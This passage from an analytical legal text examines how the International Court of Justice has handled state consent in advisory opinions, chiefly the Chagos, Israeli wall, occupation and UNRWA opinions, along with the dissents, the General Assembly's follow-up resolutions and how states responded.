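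The Chagos request was a harder test of the idea because it closely resembled a lawsuit. Britain pointed out that it had argued with Mauritius about sovereignty since the 1980s, but the majority considered the issues inseparable from decolonisation. According to the International Law Blog, the judges accepted that they would have to address legal points on which the two governments disagreed, but denied that this meant dealing with a dispute between them.

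Vice-President Xue Hanqin gave the best defence of that view. She argued that the dispute existed only because of decolonisation, since Britain had detached the islands when Mauritius was about to become independent. Britain had also promised to return them once it no longer needed them for defence, which is hard to reconcile with a long-standing dispute over title. In her view, the UN's responsibility for unfinished decolonisation has no time limit, and Mauritius did not end it by trying negotiation and arbitration first.

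By 2024 the Court's reasoning on consent had become very short. In the case on Israel's occupation, Israel argued that it had not consented and that both sides had already agreed on another way to resolve their conflict. Canada, Fiji, Hungary, Togo, Zambia and Britain also urged the Court to decline. Britain criticized the Court's test, pointing out that every legal dispute has some broader context. It wanted the judges to compare the dispute with the question and ask whether answering the question would decide the dispute.

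The Court replied that the matter was not just between Israel and Palestine, because the League and the UN had long dealt with it. The judges did not take up the comparison Britain proposed, and they left out the phrase about a broader frame of reference. Priess suggests they may have realised that the phrase added little. He calls their treatment of the consent principle "lip service".

### Judge Donoghue's objection in the Chagos case

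The American judge Joan Donoghue made the fullest case against the majority's approach in her dissenting opinion. She accepted that the Court had jurisdiction, that the request was connected with decolonisation and that the treatment of the islanders badly needed a court ruling. But she thought the majority had given too little attention to how Mauritius came to be before the Court.

Mauritius proposed taking the dispute to the Court in 2001, and Britain refused. Britain's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excluded disputes with Commonwealth members. In 2004 Mauritius indicated that it would leave the Commonwealth to get around this, and Britain extended the exclusion to former members. In 2011 Mauritius tried to open talks under the convention against racial discrimination, which it had to do before suing under that treaty, and Britain declined. The same year Mauritius began an arbitration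 under the law of the sea, but the tribunal held in 2015 that it had no jurisdiction over sovereignty. The request for an advisory opinion followed in 2017.

Donoghue compared the request with that dispute. The word "sovereignty" did not appear in the question, but Mauritius, Congo and the African Union had said the aim was for Mauritius to exercise full sovereignty over the islands. Mauritius told the judges that an answer on decolonisation would fully dispose of the sovereignty issue. The Court then found that Britain had to end its administration as rapidly as possible, which in her view could only mean giving up sovereignty to Mauritius. She contrasted this with Western Sahara, where the answer had not affected Spain's rights at the time.

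She also attacked the idea of a broader frame of reference, arguing that any dispute with enough support for the Assembly to request an opinion would fit that description, because the Assembly would not otherwise have voted for the request. She wrote that the Court still recited the rule against circumventing consent, but that its decision showed "this incantation is hollow".

She thought the judges could have given a partial answer, telling the Assembly whether colonial peoples had a right to self-determination between 1965 and 1968, and what duties that right placed on colonial powers, without applying the law to Britain. That would have respected Britain's refusal to consent, but it would have left the Assembly with the hardest part of the question, which was how the rules applied to Chagos.

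The Slovak judge Peter Tomka cast the other vote against answering, although he joined the majority on the substance. He objected that the Assembly had not dealt with the islands for about 50 years, and that it had adopted Mauritius's draft unchanged. He conceded that the Assembly had made the request its own by voting for it. But he thought the Court should go no further than the Assembly needed, especially because the request was connected to a dispute over which the Court had no jurisdiction.

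The Russian judge Kirill Gevorgian voted to answer the request and agreed with the result. In *Declaration of Judge Gevorgian*, he objected to only one paragraph, in which the Court called Britain's continued administration a wrongful act for which Britain bore international responsibility. He thought this crossed "the thin line" between advice and a judgment. The Court had made similar findings about South Africa in Namibia and about Israel's wall, but he argued that the Security Council had already found illegality in both situations. That is clearly true of Namibia but less convincing for Israel, because the 1967 resolution he cited called for a withdrawal and did not declare the occupation illegal.

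The majority considered the request's purpose, presuming that the Assembly had asked for an opinion because it needed one for its work, while Donoghue considered the effect an answer would have on Britain. The 1975 test favours her approach, since it refers to the "effect" of a reply. Her point about the broader frame is also hard to answer, because a test that every request passes cannot identify the improper ones. A stricter test would be whether the UN had been dealing with the matter before the sponsor's other options ran out. Western Sahara, the wall and the occupation would pass easily. Chagos would be doubtful, because the Assembly's clear record of concern in the 1960s was followed by decades of silence.

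| Case | Objecting state | Why the Court declined or went ahead | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Carelia, 1923 | Russia | No consent from a state outside the League; facts unavailable | 7–4 to decline |
| Peace treaties, 1950 | Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania | The question concerned procedure, not the alleged violations | 11–3 to answer |
| Western Sahara, 1975 | Spain | Decolonisation; Spain's present rights unaffected | 13–3 to answer |
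| Israel's wall, 2004 | Israel | Peace and security; the UN's responsibility for Palestine | 14–1 to answer |
| Chagos Islands, 2019 | Britain | Decolonisation and the Assembly's role in it | 12–2 to answer |
| Israeli occupation, 2024 | Israel | The long involvement of the League and the UN | 14–1 to answer |

### Whether advice can settle a dispute

The Court's oldest reply is that an opinion cannot circumvent consent because it is not binding. Priess develops this into an argument for abandoning the consent principle in advisory cases altogether. He reasons that consent protects states from the exercise of judicial power over them, and that a court exercises such power only when it decides their rights with binding force. An opinion does not do that, even if it gives a government a strong reason to change course. A state may still wish not to hear an authoritative statement that it is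 in the wrong, but Priess considers that interest too vague to outweigh the Court's duty to help other UN bodies.

Britain answered this argument in the occupation case by saying that the Court's statements of law can have legal consequences even if the Court does not intend them. The aftermath of the Chagos opinion supports Britain's point. In 2021 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had to decide whether Mauritius could draw a sea boundary with the Maldives around the islands. The chamber could not have gone ahead if Britain still had a live claim to the islands, because Britain was not a party. It accepted that the opinion was not binding, but treated it as resolving the matter in Mauritius's favour. Priess himself criticises the chamber for giving the opinion, in effect, the force of a judgment.

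If other tribunals rely on an advisory opinion's findings as settled, the losing state suffers one of the main consequences of a lawsuit it never agreed to. This makes the Court's reply to the objection weaker than it was in 1950. The Court has a better answer, which is that the UN body that asked needs the advice. The Court could not advise the General Assembly on an unlawful situation if the state responsible could forbid it from doing so.

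### When the facts are missing

A state that opposes a request can also argue that the judges lack the facts. Nobody in advisory proceedings has to prove their claims, as each side does in a lawsuit, and the state that knows most about the situation may stay away. The Permanent Court gave the lack of facts as an additional reason for refusing to give an opinion in 1923.

Spain made this argument in 1975. The judges replied that the test is whether they have enough information to reach a judicial conclusion on the disputed facts they need to decide, regardless of whether a particular state has cooperated. They had plenty, because Spain, Morocco and Mauritania had all filed extensive documents. The test is sensible, since a state could otherwise block an opinion by withholding evidence, but it was easy to meet here, where the interested states all took part.

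The wall case was harder because Israel's written statement dealt mainly with whether the Court should answer and did not present a full defence of the wall. The judges relied largely on reports by the UN Secretary-General and other UN material. They noted that Israel's statement also touched on its security concerns and that more of its views were on the public record. They decided by 14 votes to one that they had enough information to give an opinion.

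Judge Thomas Buergenthal, an American, was the only judge who voted against giving the opinion on Israel's wall. He said that a full examination might show that some or all of the wall was illegal, but he objected that the Court had rejected Israel's arguments about self-defence and military necessity without seriously examining the attacks that Israel said the wall was there to stop. The UN's dossier barely covered those attacks. He thought the judges could not blame Israel for the gap, because a state has no duty to take part in advisory proceedings or to prove its case there.

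Buergenthal's objection about missing evidence applies to some parts of an opinion more than others. The judges did not need Israeli intelligence to establish that much of the wall stood on occupied land, or which treaties applied there. But to decide whether a particular stretch was necessary to stop attacks, they needed evidence about the terrain, past attacks and the alternatives. A court that lacks such evidence can state the rule and leave its application open. Buergenthal thought the Court should have declined the whole request, but his reasons equally support a narrower answer.

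In the occupation case, Israel's allies again argued that the Court lacked enough information, and they also claimed that the questions were biased. The Court rejected both arguments. A submission in that case, printed in Justice (2025), a magazine for Jewish lawyers, shows how opponents now build their argument. It quotes Donoghue and Tomka on consent and also cites Judge Pieter Kooijmans, who wrote in 2004 that the Court should correct a slanted question on its own initiative.

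### Three views of the principle

The Court has never renounced the consent principle in advisory cases, although many scholars regard it as dead. The Court repeated the 1975 test in 2019 and said in 2024 that it still followed its earlier case law. Those scholars can point to an unbroken run of answers since 1950, and to judges who distinguished each new case on broader grounds than the last.

A second view, which Burton quotes from other writers, is that the principle survives only in rhetoric. This describes the results accurately but does not explain why the judges keep a rule they never apply, and it may underrate the rule's influence on what they write. In the Chagos case, the Court never explicitly said that Mauritius had sovereignty, and its decision to answer depended on treating sovereignty as a separate issue from the question before it.

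Before the Chagos opinion, Burton argued that the principle is really a power to refuse requests. The judges established that power in 1923. The League had not settled whether the Court would act as its legal adviser, obliged to answer, or as an independent court, and the judges chose independence by refusing a request. Later judges kept the power but let the protection for states shrink. Burton thinks it is a mistake to look for a precise rule about bilateral disputes, because the Court wants room to decide each case in its context.

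This explains the record best. It also explains why the Court has not taken Priess's advice to discard the principle openly, since doing so would reduce its control over future requests. But neither sponsors nor objectors can know in advance what the judges will consider improper.

Priess explains the pattern of answers differently, suggesting that the Court may in practice be making an exception for disputes that threaten international peace or involve obligations owed to all states, because the community of states then has a legitimate interest in the answer. Every request the Court has answered over a consent objection since 1975 fits one of these descriptions. The judges have not adopted the exception as a rule, but it helps a sponsor more than the phrase about a broader frame, because it identifies what a request needs to contain.

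### What the Court could still refuse

The clearest candidate for a request that evades consent is a bilateral dispute brought in the UN's name. Suppose two neighbours disagree about where a river boundary runs under an old treaty. The UN has never discussed the dispute, fighting is unlikely and no other state has a legal interest. One neighbour refuses to go to court, so the other persuades the Assembly to ask who owns an island in the river. The Assembly would have no use for the answer except to tell one member that its claim had failed. If the deciding evidence were also in the archives of the state that refused, the request would have almost every feature that troubled the judges in 1923.

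The Court presumes that the General Assembly needs the opinions it requests, and Priess finds it increasingly hard to imagine the judges turning down a request from an authorised body. But a specialised agency has to stay within its field of work, which the World Health Organization failed to do in its request about nuclear weapons.

Judges may also oppose answering a request for reasons unrelated to consent. In the Kosovo case, the closest recent vote on whether to answer, five of 14 judges wanted to decline, mainly because the Security Council, not the Assembly, was handling the situation in Kosovo. A sponsor that takes up a matter already before the Council should therefore explain what the Assembly itself intends to do with the opinion.

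A state resisting a request has a more realistic chance of getting a narrower opinion than a refusal. In the Chagos case, Germany proposed a limited answer, and Judges Donoghue, Tomka and Gevorgian each wanted the Court to say less about Britain's conduct. They did not persuade the majority. But a judge who is uneasy about consent can more easily vote to state the general rules than to refuse the Assembly's request, and a government that argues only for refusal gives such a judge few arguments for a narrower opinion.

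## Israel's wall and occupation: opinions against a state shielded by a veto

Israel is not a great power and has no veto. But the United States has repeatedly used its veto to keep the Security Council from acting against Israel, so governments seeking Council action face much the same obstacle as they would in a complaint against the United States. The request for an opinion on the wall followed such a veto. On 14 October 2003 the United States blocked a Council draft on the wall. The General Assembly reconvened its emergency session six days later, according to the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall* (2004). The United States does not always protect Israel in the Council, however. In December 2016 it abstained on Resolution 2334, which let the Council declare Israel's settlements illegal.

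Israel is more exposed to third-state duties than a permanent member is, because it buys weapons abroad, sells heavily to Europe and needs the goodwill of other governments. Those duties could do it some harm even if the Council never acts. The Court has now given three opinions on Israel's conduct, and the first, more than 20 years old, is old enough for its effects to be assessed.

### What the judges found about the wall

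Israel began building the barrier in 2002, during a wave of Palestinian suicide bombings. According to UN figures in the Supreme Court of Israel's *Mara'abe v. The Prime Minister of Israel*, about 180 kilometres stood or were under construction in late 2003, including only 8.5 kilometres of concrete wall. The planned route ran well inside the West Bank in places. It would leave 16.6 per cent of the territory and 237,000 Palestinians, most of them in East Jerusalem, between the barrier and the Green Line, the 1949 armistice line.

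The ICJ considered only the parts of the wall's route in occupied territory. It cited reports that the wall surrounded Qalqiliya, a town of about 40,000 people, leaving one military checkpoint open from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. Some 600 businesses there had closed, and at least 6,000 people had left. The court found that Israel had seized and destroyed property in breach of the 1907 Hague Regulations and the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in war and under occupation. It also found that the wall restricted Palestinians' movement, work, schooling and health care, and obstructed their right to self-determination.

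The Court then considered whether security could justify the harm. Some of the rules have exceptions for military need. An occupier may destroy property, for example, if military operations make it absolutely necessary, but it may never move its own civilians into the territory. The Court was "not convinced" that Israel needed to build the wall along this route to protect itself. It also rejected a plea of necessity, which excuses a breach only if the state had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It dismissed Israel's claim of self-defence in a few sentences. It accepted that Israel had a right and a duty to protect its citizens from deadly attacks, but only by lawful means.

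The judges concluded, by 14 votes to one, that Israel had to stop building the wall in occupied territory, dismantle the parts already built there and repeal the related laws and orders. Israel also had to return the land it had taken, or pay compensation where it could not, and compensate anyone else who had suffered material damage.

By 13 votes to two, the judges found that other states must not recognise the situation created by the wall or help maintain it, and that parties to the Fourth Geneva Convention must ensure that Israel complies with humanitarian law. The Dutch judge Pieter Kooijmans had reservations about some of the Court's reasoning, but this was the only paragraph he voted against. He argued that a court's findings should directly affect what the addressee does, and he thought the duties of non-recognition and of ensuring Israel's compliance did not. His objection has some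 force, because a duty not to recognise the wall changes little for governments that had never accepted it as lawful, whereas the duty not to help maintain the situation rules out specific acts, such as supplying materials for the wall.

### The 2004 resolution and the register of damage

On 20 July 2004, 11 days after the opinion, the Assembly demanded that Israel comply with it, by 150 votes to six, with ten abstentions. The request for the opinion had won only 90 votes. The United Nations' *General Assembly Emergency Session Overwhelmingly Demands Israel's Compliance* shows how the sponsors gained more support. Jordan introduced the text for the Arab Group, and the Netherlands asked for a pause so that the European Union could discuss it. Liechtenstein then proposed amendments that called on the Palestinian Authority to restrain groups planning attacks and affirmed that states may protect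 their citizens from deadly violence. Every EU member voted for the amended text, although the Union said it still disagreed with parts of the opinion.

In the same resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to set up a register of damage caused by the wall. The register's office opened in Vienna after a further resolution in December 2006 and has collected tens of thousands of claims from Palestinians. It can record losses but cannot value them or pay compensation. The register would be useful if Israel ever agreed to compensate claimants, since evidence of who farmed which field becomes harder to find with time.

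The Court had asked both the Assembly and the Security Council to consider further action, but only the Council can compel a state to do anything. Gaston notes in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (2026) that the Court expects the Assembly to refer matters that need coercive measures back to the Council. A permanent member can therefore veto enforcement of an opinion, even though it could not veto the Assembly's request for one.

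### The Israeli Supreme Court's answer

The barrier did move in places, mainly because of Israel's own courts. On 30 June 2004, nine days before the ICJ gave its opinion, the Israeli Supreme Court ruled on about 40 kilometres of the route near Jerusalem in the *Beit Sourik* case. It accepted that the army was building for security and not to draw a political border, and that it could seize land for this purpose if it paid compensation. But the judges also required each segment to be proportionate, which they tested in three steps:

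1. The segment had to serve its security purpose.
2. The army had to choose the least harmful means of achieving that purpose.
3. The harm to residents had to be in reasonable proportion to the security gained.

Several segments failed the third step. One cut farmers off from their land, and the army's system of permits and gates did not solve the problem. Another created what the judges called "a veritable chokehold" on daily life. The court annulled the orders for these segments, and the army redrew the route.

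In September 2005, an enlarged panel of the Supreme Court of Israel decided in *Mara'abe* whether the ICJ's opinion changed the court's approach. The barrier had enclosed Palestinian villages together with Alfei Menashe, a settlement four kilometres inside the West Bank. The court unanimously ordered the state to look for a route that would do less harm to the villagers. But it also held that the army could build inside occupied territory to protect settlers, according to *Mara'abe et al. v. The Prime Minister of Israel et al* (2005), a summary by the Israeli human rights group HaMoked.

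Aharon Barak, president of Israel's Supreme Court, wrote that the ICJ's reading of international law deserved weight, but that its conclusion did not oblige Israel's judges to find every segment of the wall unlawful. He attributed the different results mainly to the evidence. The ICJ had assessed the route as a whole, relying on a UN dossier that had gaps on attacks against Israelis, while the Israeli judges had heard from the army and examined one segment at a time.

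This explains part of the disagreement, but the two courts also differed on the law. The ICJ considered the settlements illegal, so it could hardly accept a detour into the West Bank to protect them. The Israeli court thought the army could protect the settlers' lives whether or not the settlements were legal. The ICJ said Israel had to remove the barrier from occupied land, while the Israeli court often required the state only to move it closer to the Green Line.

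It is hard to say how much the opinion contributed to the changes in the route. *Beit Sourik* was decided before the opinion and relied on the same treaties. In February 2005 the Israeli cabinet approved a new route that took in less of the West Bank, largely to comply with *Beit Sourik*. The opinion may have made it harder for the judges in *Mara'abe* to leave the Alfei Menashe route unchanged, and they devoted much of their ruling to the opinion. But the villagers won because a court that the army obeys applied its own test. Israel kept building elsewhere, and by the early 2020s about two-thirds of a planned 710 kilometres had been built, most of it inside the West Bank.

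### Why the Court found the whole occupation unlawful

The 2022 request asked how Israel's policies affected the legal status of its occupation of the Palestinian territories, and on 19 July 2024 the Court answered that Israel's continued presence there was unlawful. The judges had not decided in 2004 whether Israel could lawfully remain.

The length of the occupation did not by itself make it unlawful. In its summary of the opinion, the International Court of Justice (2024) said that humanitarian law sets no time limit on an occupation, even one of more than 57 years. Under that law, however, occupation is a temporary response to military need and can never give the occupier title to the land. Whether the occupier may stay depends on other rules, above all the ban on acquiring territory by force and the right of peoples to self-determination.

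The judges then concluded that Israel had designed its policies in the territory to last indefinitely, and that they amounted to annexing large parts of it. They cited the growth of settlements, the roads and other infrastructure serving them, the application of Israeli law, the use of water and other resources for settlers, and the proclamation of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. They also found that Israel discriminated systematically against Palestinians and had breached Article 3 of the convention against racial discrimination, which prohibits segregation and apartheid, though they did not say which of the two they meant.

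The final step in the argument is the most disputed. A state can break the rules of occupation without losing its right to be in the territory, just as an army can commit crimes in a war it was entitled to fight. The majority thought Israel had gone beyond such breaches by using its position as occupier to annex land and deny Palestinians self-determination. In its view, this "sustained abuse" made Israel's presence unlawful throughout the territory it had occupied in 1967, including places it had not tried to annex.

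Gaza is the hardest part of that territory to fit into the argument, because Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers in 2005. The judges decided Israel still had obligations there in proportion to the control it kept, for example over the borders, airspace and trade. They did not consider Israel's conduct in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, because the Assembly had requested the opinion about nine months before the attack.

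The judges of the International Court of Justice were more divided over the occupation than they had been over the wall. *Legal Consequences arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel* (2024) records the votes on the occupation.

| Finding | Wall, 2004 | Occupation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The wall, or Israel's continued presence, is unlawful | 14–1 | 11–4 |
| Israel must end the unlawful situation | 14–1 | 11–4 |
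| Israel must stop new settlement activity and evacuate settlers | No separate vote | 14–1 |
| Israel must make reparation | 14–1 | 14–1 |
| Other states must not recognise the situation or help maintain it | 13–2 | 12–3 |
| The UN should consider further action | 14–1 | 12–3 |

Julia Sebutinde, the Ugandan vice-president, voted against every finding on the substance. Judges Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham and Bogdan Aurescu joined her in voting against the finding that Israel's presence was unlawful, but they agreed with the majority that Israel had to evacuate its settlers and make reparation. The dispute among the other 14 judges was therefore about whether the breaches made the occupation itself illegal. Despite his vote on that question, Tomka also agreed that other states had a duty not to help Israel maintain the situation.

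### Security and negotiations

In a joint opinion, Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu accused the majority of jumping from the finding that Israel's policies were illegal to the conclusion that its presence was illegal too. They also thought the majority had paid too little attention to Israel's security and to the agreements under which the two sides were meant to negotiate. Israel and the United States have made similar objections, in stronger terms, since 2004.

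After the 2024 opinion, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that the Jewish people could not be occupiers in their own land. The US State Department agreed that the settlements were inconsistent with international law but worried that the opinion's breadth would make the conflict harder to resolve. Washington had made a similar argument in 2004, when it told the Assembly that only negotiation could produce a durable solution.

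The Court replied that security concerns cannot override the ban on taking territory by force. This is persuasive about annexation, since moving civilians into a hostile area is unlikely to protect them, but less satisfying about withdrawal. Israel had left Gaza in 2005, and Hamas attacked from there in 2023, so an Israeli government will want to know who would control the West Bank after its soldiers left. The judges said that Israel should leave "as rapidly as possible" and that the Assembly and the Security Council should work out how, but did not make withdrawal depend on a security arrangement.

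On negotiations, the judges held that the Oslo Accords, the agreements Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed in the 1990s, did not allow Israel to annex land or stay permanently for security reasons. The Court still allowed for the two sides to agree on changes to the 1967 lines. Belgium told the Assembly that the occupation itself was damaging the chances of peace. The last serious talks on a final settlement collapsed in 2014, so the opinion almost certainly did not interrupt them. The stronger version of the American argument is that a ruling in the Palestinians' favour gives them less reason to compromise in future talks, but any correct ruling on their rights would do the same.

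The critics also call the opinions one-sided. Papua New Guinea complained in 2024 that the Court had looked only at Israel's actions. The criticism applies mainly to the requests, since the Assembly asked each time only about Israel's conduct. In 2004 the Court added that both sides had to respect humanitarian law and that both had acted illegally, but it placed no specific duties on the Palestinians.

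### The twelve-month deadline

The Court had said that Israel must end its presence in the occupied territory "as rapidly as possible". The UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the legal consequences* (2024), adopted on 18 September, demanded that Israel do so within 12 months. It also went into more detail than the Court about what other states should do. It called on them to take steps towards ending imports from the settlements, and towards stopping arms transfers where there were reasonable grounds to suspect that Israel might use the weapons in the occupied territory. It also called for sanctions on people who help maintain the occupation, and for another register of damage.

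The text passed by 124 votes to 14, with 43 abstentions, a weaker result than in 2004. The United Nations record of the debate suggests that the details of the text reduced support for it. Switzerland had no doubt that the occupation was illegal but abstained because of the deadline. Australia abstained because it thought the Assembly was asking more of other states than the Court had. New Zealand voted in favour, although it called the deadline "frankly unrealistic", and Singapore did so despite serious reservations about using opinions to bypass consent. The sponsors had accepted amendments in 2004 to win over European governments. The 2024 text was more demanding, and some governments that accepted the Court's conclusion did not vote for it.

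Israel did not comply, and its forces and settlers were still in place when the deadline passed on 18 September 2025. In May it had announced 22 new settlements in the West Bank, and in August it had approved about 3,400 homes in E1, an area east of Jerusalem where construction would largely separate the north of the West Bank from the south. The United States also moved away from what the Assembly had asked. Joe Biden had imposed sanctions on violent settlers in February 2024, before the opinion, but Donald Trump revoked them when he returned to office in January 2025.

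### Measures that follow from the opinion and measures that follow from the war

Other governments have done more, but often for reasons unrelated to the opinion. The UN Secretary-General's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the legal consequences* (2024), the main official survey, summarised replies from 32 states three months after the resolution. They reported labelling settlement goods, warning companies about doing business in settlements, writing clauses into trade agreements to exclude occupied land, and reviewing arms licences. The duties the Court set out seem to require steps of this kind, but the survey does not show that the opinion caused them. Fewer than a fifth of UN members replied, and some of the measures predated the opinion. The European Union, for example, issued guidance on labelling settlement goods in 2015.

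Ireland is the clearest case of the opinion changing a government's policy. For years Irish ministers had opposed a bill to ban trade with the settlements, because they thought EU law did not allow one member to act alone. After the 2024 opinion, the government took new legal advice and said the Court had changed the context. In June 2025 it published a draft ban on settlement goods, though not services. An opinion can have this effect when a government is already sympathetic and needs a legal reason to act.

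Arms restrictions are more often about Gaza. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 export licences because of a clear risk that Israel would use the equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law there. In August 2025, after Israel decided to take over Gaza City, Germany halted exports of weapons that could be used in Gaza. It lifted the restriction that November. The 2024 opinion did not cover Israel's conduct in the war, so neither measure depended on it. A Spanish decree of September 2025 banned both arms sales to Israel and imports from the settlements. Its title referred to genocide in Gaza, but the ban on settlement goods is close to what the Assembly had asked for after the opinion.

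The opinion played a limited part in the recognition of Palestine. It does not require states to recognise Palestine, and Ireland, Norway and Spain had already done so in May 2024. But the Assembly's 2024 resolution also called for an international conference on a two-state solution, which France and Saudi Arabia chaired in New York in July 2025. France recognised Palestine when the conference resumed on 22 September, a day after Australia, Britain and Canada did. The opinion therefore helped to provide the occasion, but the war had more to do with the decision itself, at least in Britain's case. The British government had said in July that it would recognise Palestine unless Israel acted to end the suffering in Gaza and committed itself to a lasting peace.

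The Court also left governments to work out much of the detail. Two years after the opinion, Abbas (2026) was still asking in *Self-Determination and Judicial Silence* what duties the Palestinians' right to self-determination creates for other states. A ban on dates grown in settlements follows fairly easily from a duty not to help maintain the occupation. The duty is less clear for a bank that lends to an Israeli company with a branch in a settlement, or for a government that sells Israel aircraft parts. A cautious government can read the duty narrowly and still say that it accepts the opinion.

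### Israel's duties to UN agencies

The opinion of 22 October 2025 dealt with Israel's laws against UNRWA, the UN refugee agency. The laws barred UNRWA from operating in territory Israel claimed as its own and banned Israeli officials from any contact with it. The Secretary-General had warned that nobody could replace UNRWA, which provided health services to 1.1 million people in Gaza and food to 1.9 million.

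The judges found that Israel had to ensure Palestinians had essential supplies and let relief through, including from UNRWA. According to UNU-CPR, they based these duties on humanitarian law, and also said that Israel must cooperate with the UN in good faith and respect its immunities. That made the opinion harder to dismiss as a ruling on the wider conflict, because Israel owes some of these duties to the UN as a member state.

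Israel's main objection was that Hamas had infiltrated UNRWA. The UN itself had concluded in August 2024 that nine employees might have taken part in the 7 October attack, and had ended their employment. But the Court found that Israel had not substantiated its claim that a significant share of the agency's staff belonged to Hamas. When the Assembly debated the opinion, Germany voted for the resolution but said that UNRWA urgently needed more substantial reforms.

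That resolution passed on 12 December 2025 by 139 votes to 12, with 19 abstentions, almost the same as the vote on the request a year earlier. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Welcoming International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* records the arguments. Norway, introducing the text, said it was meant to protect basic humanitarian rules and was not directed against any state. Israel's representative told the Assembly, "We are done with UNRWA." The United States called the opinion baseless and said that forcing a country to work with a particular organisation would infringe its sovereignty.

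Singapore, which voted in favour, noted the Court's acknowledgement that a state can decide whether to accept an organisation's headquarters or regional office in its own territory. This partly answers the American objection, but it does not help Israel in East Jerusalem or Gaza, which the Court regards as occupied. Russia welcomed the resolution but pointed out that advisory opinions cannot create legal obligations. Israel's obligations here, however, come from the UN Charter and the treaties it has joined.

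Four days before the vote, Israeli authorities had entered UNRWA's compound in East Jerusalem without permission. Syria, speaking for the Arab states that host Palestinian refugees, said the authorities had seized equipment, cut off water and electricity and replaced the UN flag with Israel's. In January 2026 Israel began demolishing buildings in the compound. More aid had reached Gaza after the ceasefire of October 2025, but this resulted from a US-brokered deal, and the United States insisted that UNRWA would have no part in it.

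## Britain and the Chagos Islands: an opinion against a permanent member

Unlike Israel, Britain has its own veto in the Security Council. In February 2019 the Court told Britain to end its rule over the Chagos Islands, the site of a major American military base. Britain rejected the opinion and still claimed the islands, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty to hand them to Mauritius. Britain has not ratified the treaty, because the United States turned against the deal.

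### Detachment and expulsion

The Chagos Archipelago is a chain of more than 60 islands in the Indian Ocean, south of the Maldives. France ceded it to Britain in 1814, and for the next 150 years Britain ran it as a dependency of its colony of Mauritius. In February 1964 the United States told Britain it wanted military facilities on Diego Garcia, the largest island. According to the ICJ's *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019), British officials agreed to recommend that Britain acquire the land, move the population and pay compensation, while the Americans would pay to build and maintain the base.

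Mauritius was then negotiating its independence. At a conference in London in September 1965, its premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, said he would rather lease the islands than give them up. British ministers privately concluded that if he did not agree, they would have to detach the islands by force and pay compensation. Ramgoolam suggested that Britain grant independence first and let his government negotiate over Diego Garcia afterwards, but the British replied that a lease would not satisfy the Americans. On 23 September he accepted detachment in principle. In return, Britain offered up to £3 million and promised to return the islands once it no longer needed the facilities. The next day Britain announced that it favoured independence for Mauritius.

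In November 1965 Britain combined the Chagos Islands with three island groups taken from Seychelles to form a new colony, the British Indian Ocean Territory. It returned those three groups when Seychelles became independent. In December 1966 Britain agreed to let the United States use the territory for defence for 50 years. A minute the two governments agreed the same day listed "resettling any inhabitants" among the measures Britain would take.

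Between 1967 and 1973 Britain emptied the Chagos Islands. It barred people who had left from returning and removed the rest by force. It removed most of those on Diego Garcia in July and September 1971. In all, Britain displaced as many as 2,000 people, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). About 2,500 personnel, mostly American, now live on Diego Garcia, and the base there has supported American operations from Vietnam to Afghanistan.

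### The findings on self-determination

Britain's case depended on Ramgoolam's agreement. If the people of Mauritius had validly consented to losing the islands, Britain had done nothing wrong in 1965. The judges therefore had to decide what kind of consent the law required at the time, and whether Mauritius had given it.

The judges began with the right of peoples to self-determination. The best-known treaties setting out this right came later, so they had to show that it was already part of customary law. They relied mainly on a General Assembly resolution of December 1960, which called for a rapid end to colonialism and condemned any attempt to break up a country's territory. In their view, the resolution stated a customary rule, and the wave of independence that followed confirmed it. They also held that the right of a colony's people applies to the whole of its territory. Nobody in the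 proceedings cited a case after 1960 in which a UN body had accepted as lawful a colonial power's keeping part of a colony for itself. A colonial power could therefore detach territory only if this reflected the "freely expressed and genuine will" of the people.

The 1965 agreement failed that test because the ministers who gave it were still under Britain's authority. The judges could follow the negotiations closely because the case file contained the official British records from the 1960s. They therefore did not face the gaps in evidence that troubled Judge Buergenthal in the case on Israel's wall.

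The ICJ concluded that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius in 1968, and that its continued administration of the islands was a wrongful act. Britain had to end that administration "as rapidly as possible". The judges adopted these conclusions by 13 votes to one, with Joan Donoghue dissenting because she objected to answering the request at all.

By the same majority, the Court said that all UN members had to cooperate with the UN to complete the decolonisation of Mauritius, and it left the General Assembly to decide how. Unlike in the wall opinion, it did not tell other states to withhold recognition or assistance. The Court also left the Assembly to deal with the islanders' return, which it described as a matter of human rights.

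Britain's best argument on the substance was that Mauritius had reaffirmed the 1965 agreement after independence. An arbitral tribunal had also held in 2015 that the agreement was legally binding. The reaffirmations deserved more attention, because an independent government can give the free consent that a colonial one cannot. But the Assembly had asked whether Britain had completed decolonisation lawfully in 1968, and later conduct could not easily change the answer. Mauritius's later conduct also did not all support Britain's case, since by 1980 its prime minister was asking for the islands back in a speech to the Assembly.

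### The rejection and the six-month deadline

Britain first attacked the request for the opinion. On 26 February 2019, the day after the opinion, the Foreign Office minister Alan Duncan called the request a "misuse of powers" by the General Assembly (Cowburn, 2019, *Foreign Office minister accuses UN General Assembly of 'misuse of powers'*). The government formally rejected the opinion on 30 April in a written statement, saying it had considered the opinion carefully but did "not share the Court's approach" (Parallel Parliament, 2019). It repeated its 1965 promise to hand over the islands when it no longer needed them for defence. It also said that the base's work was "only possible under the sovereignty of the United Kingdom", a claim it later abandoned.

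The African states in the Assembly wanted a follow-up resolution with a deadline. Britain and the United States wrote to every UN member asking them to vote against it, according to TLIO's *UN demands Britain relinquish control over Chagos Islands*. On 22 May 2019 the Assembly adopted the resolution by 116 votes to six, with 56 abstentions. Britain and the United States won over just four other governments, those of Australia, Hungary, Israel and the Maldives.

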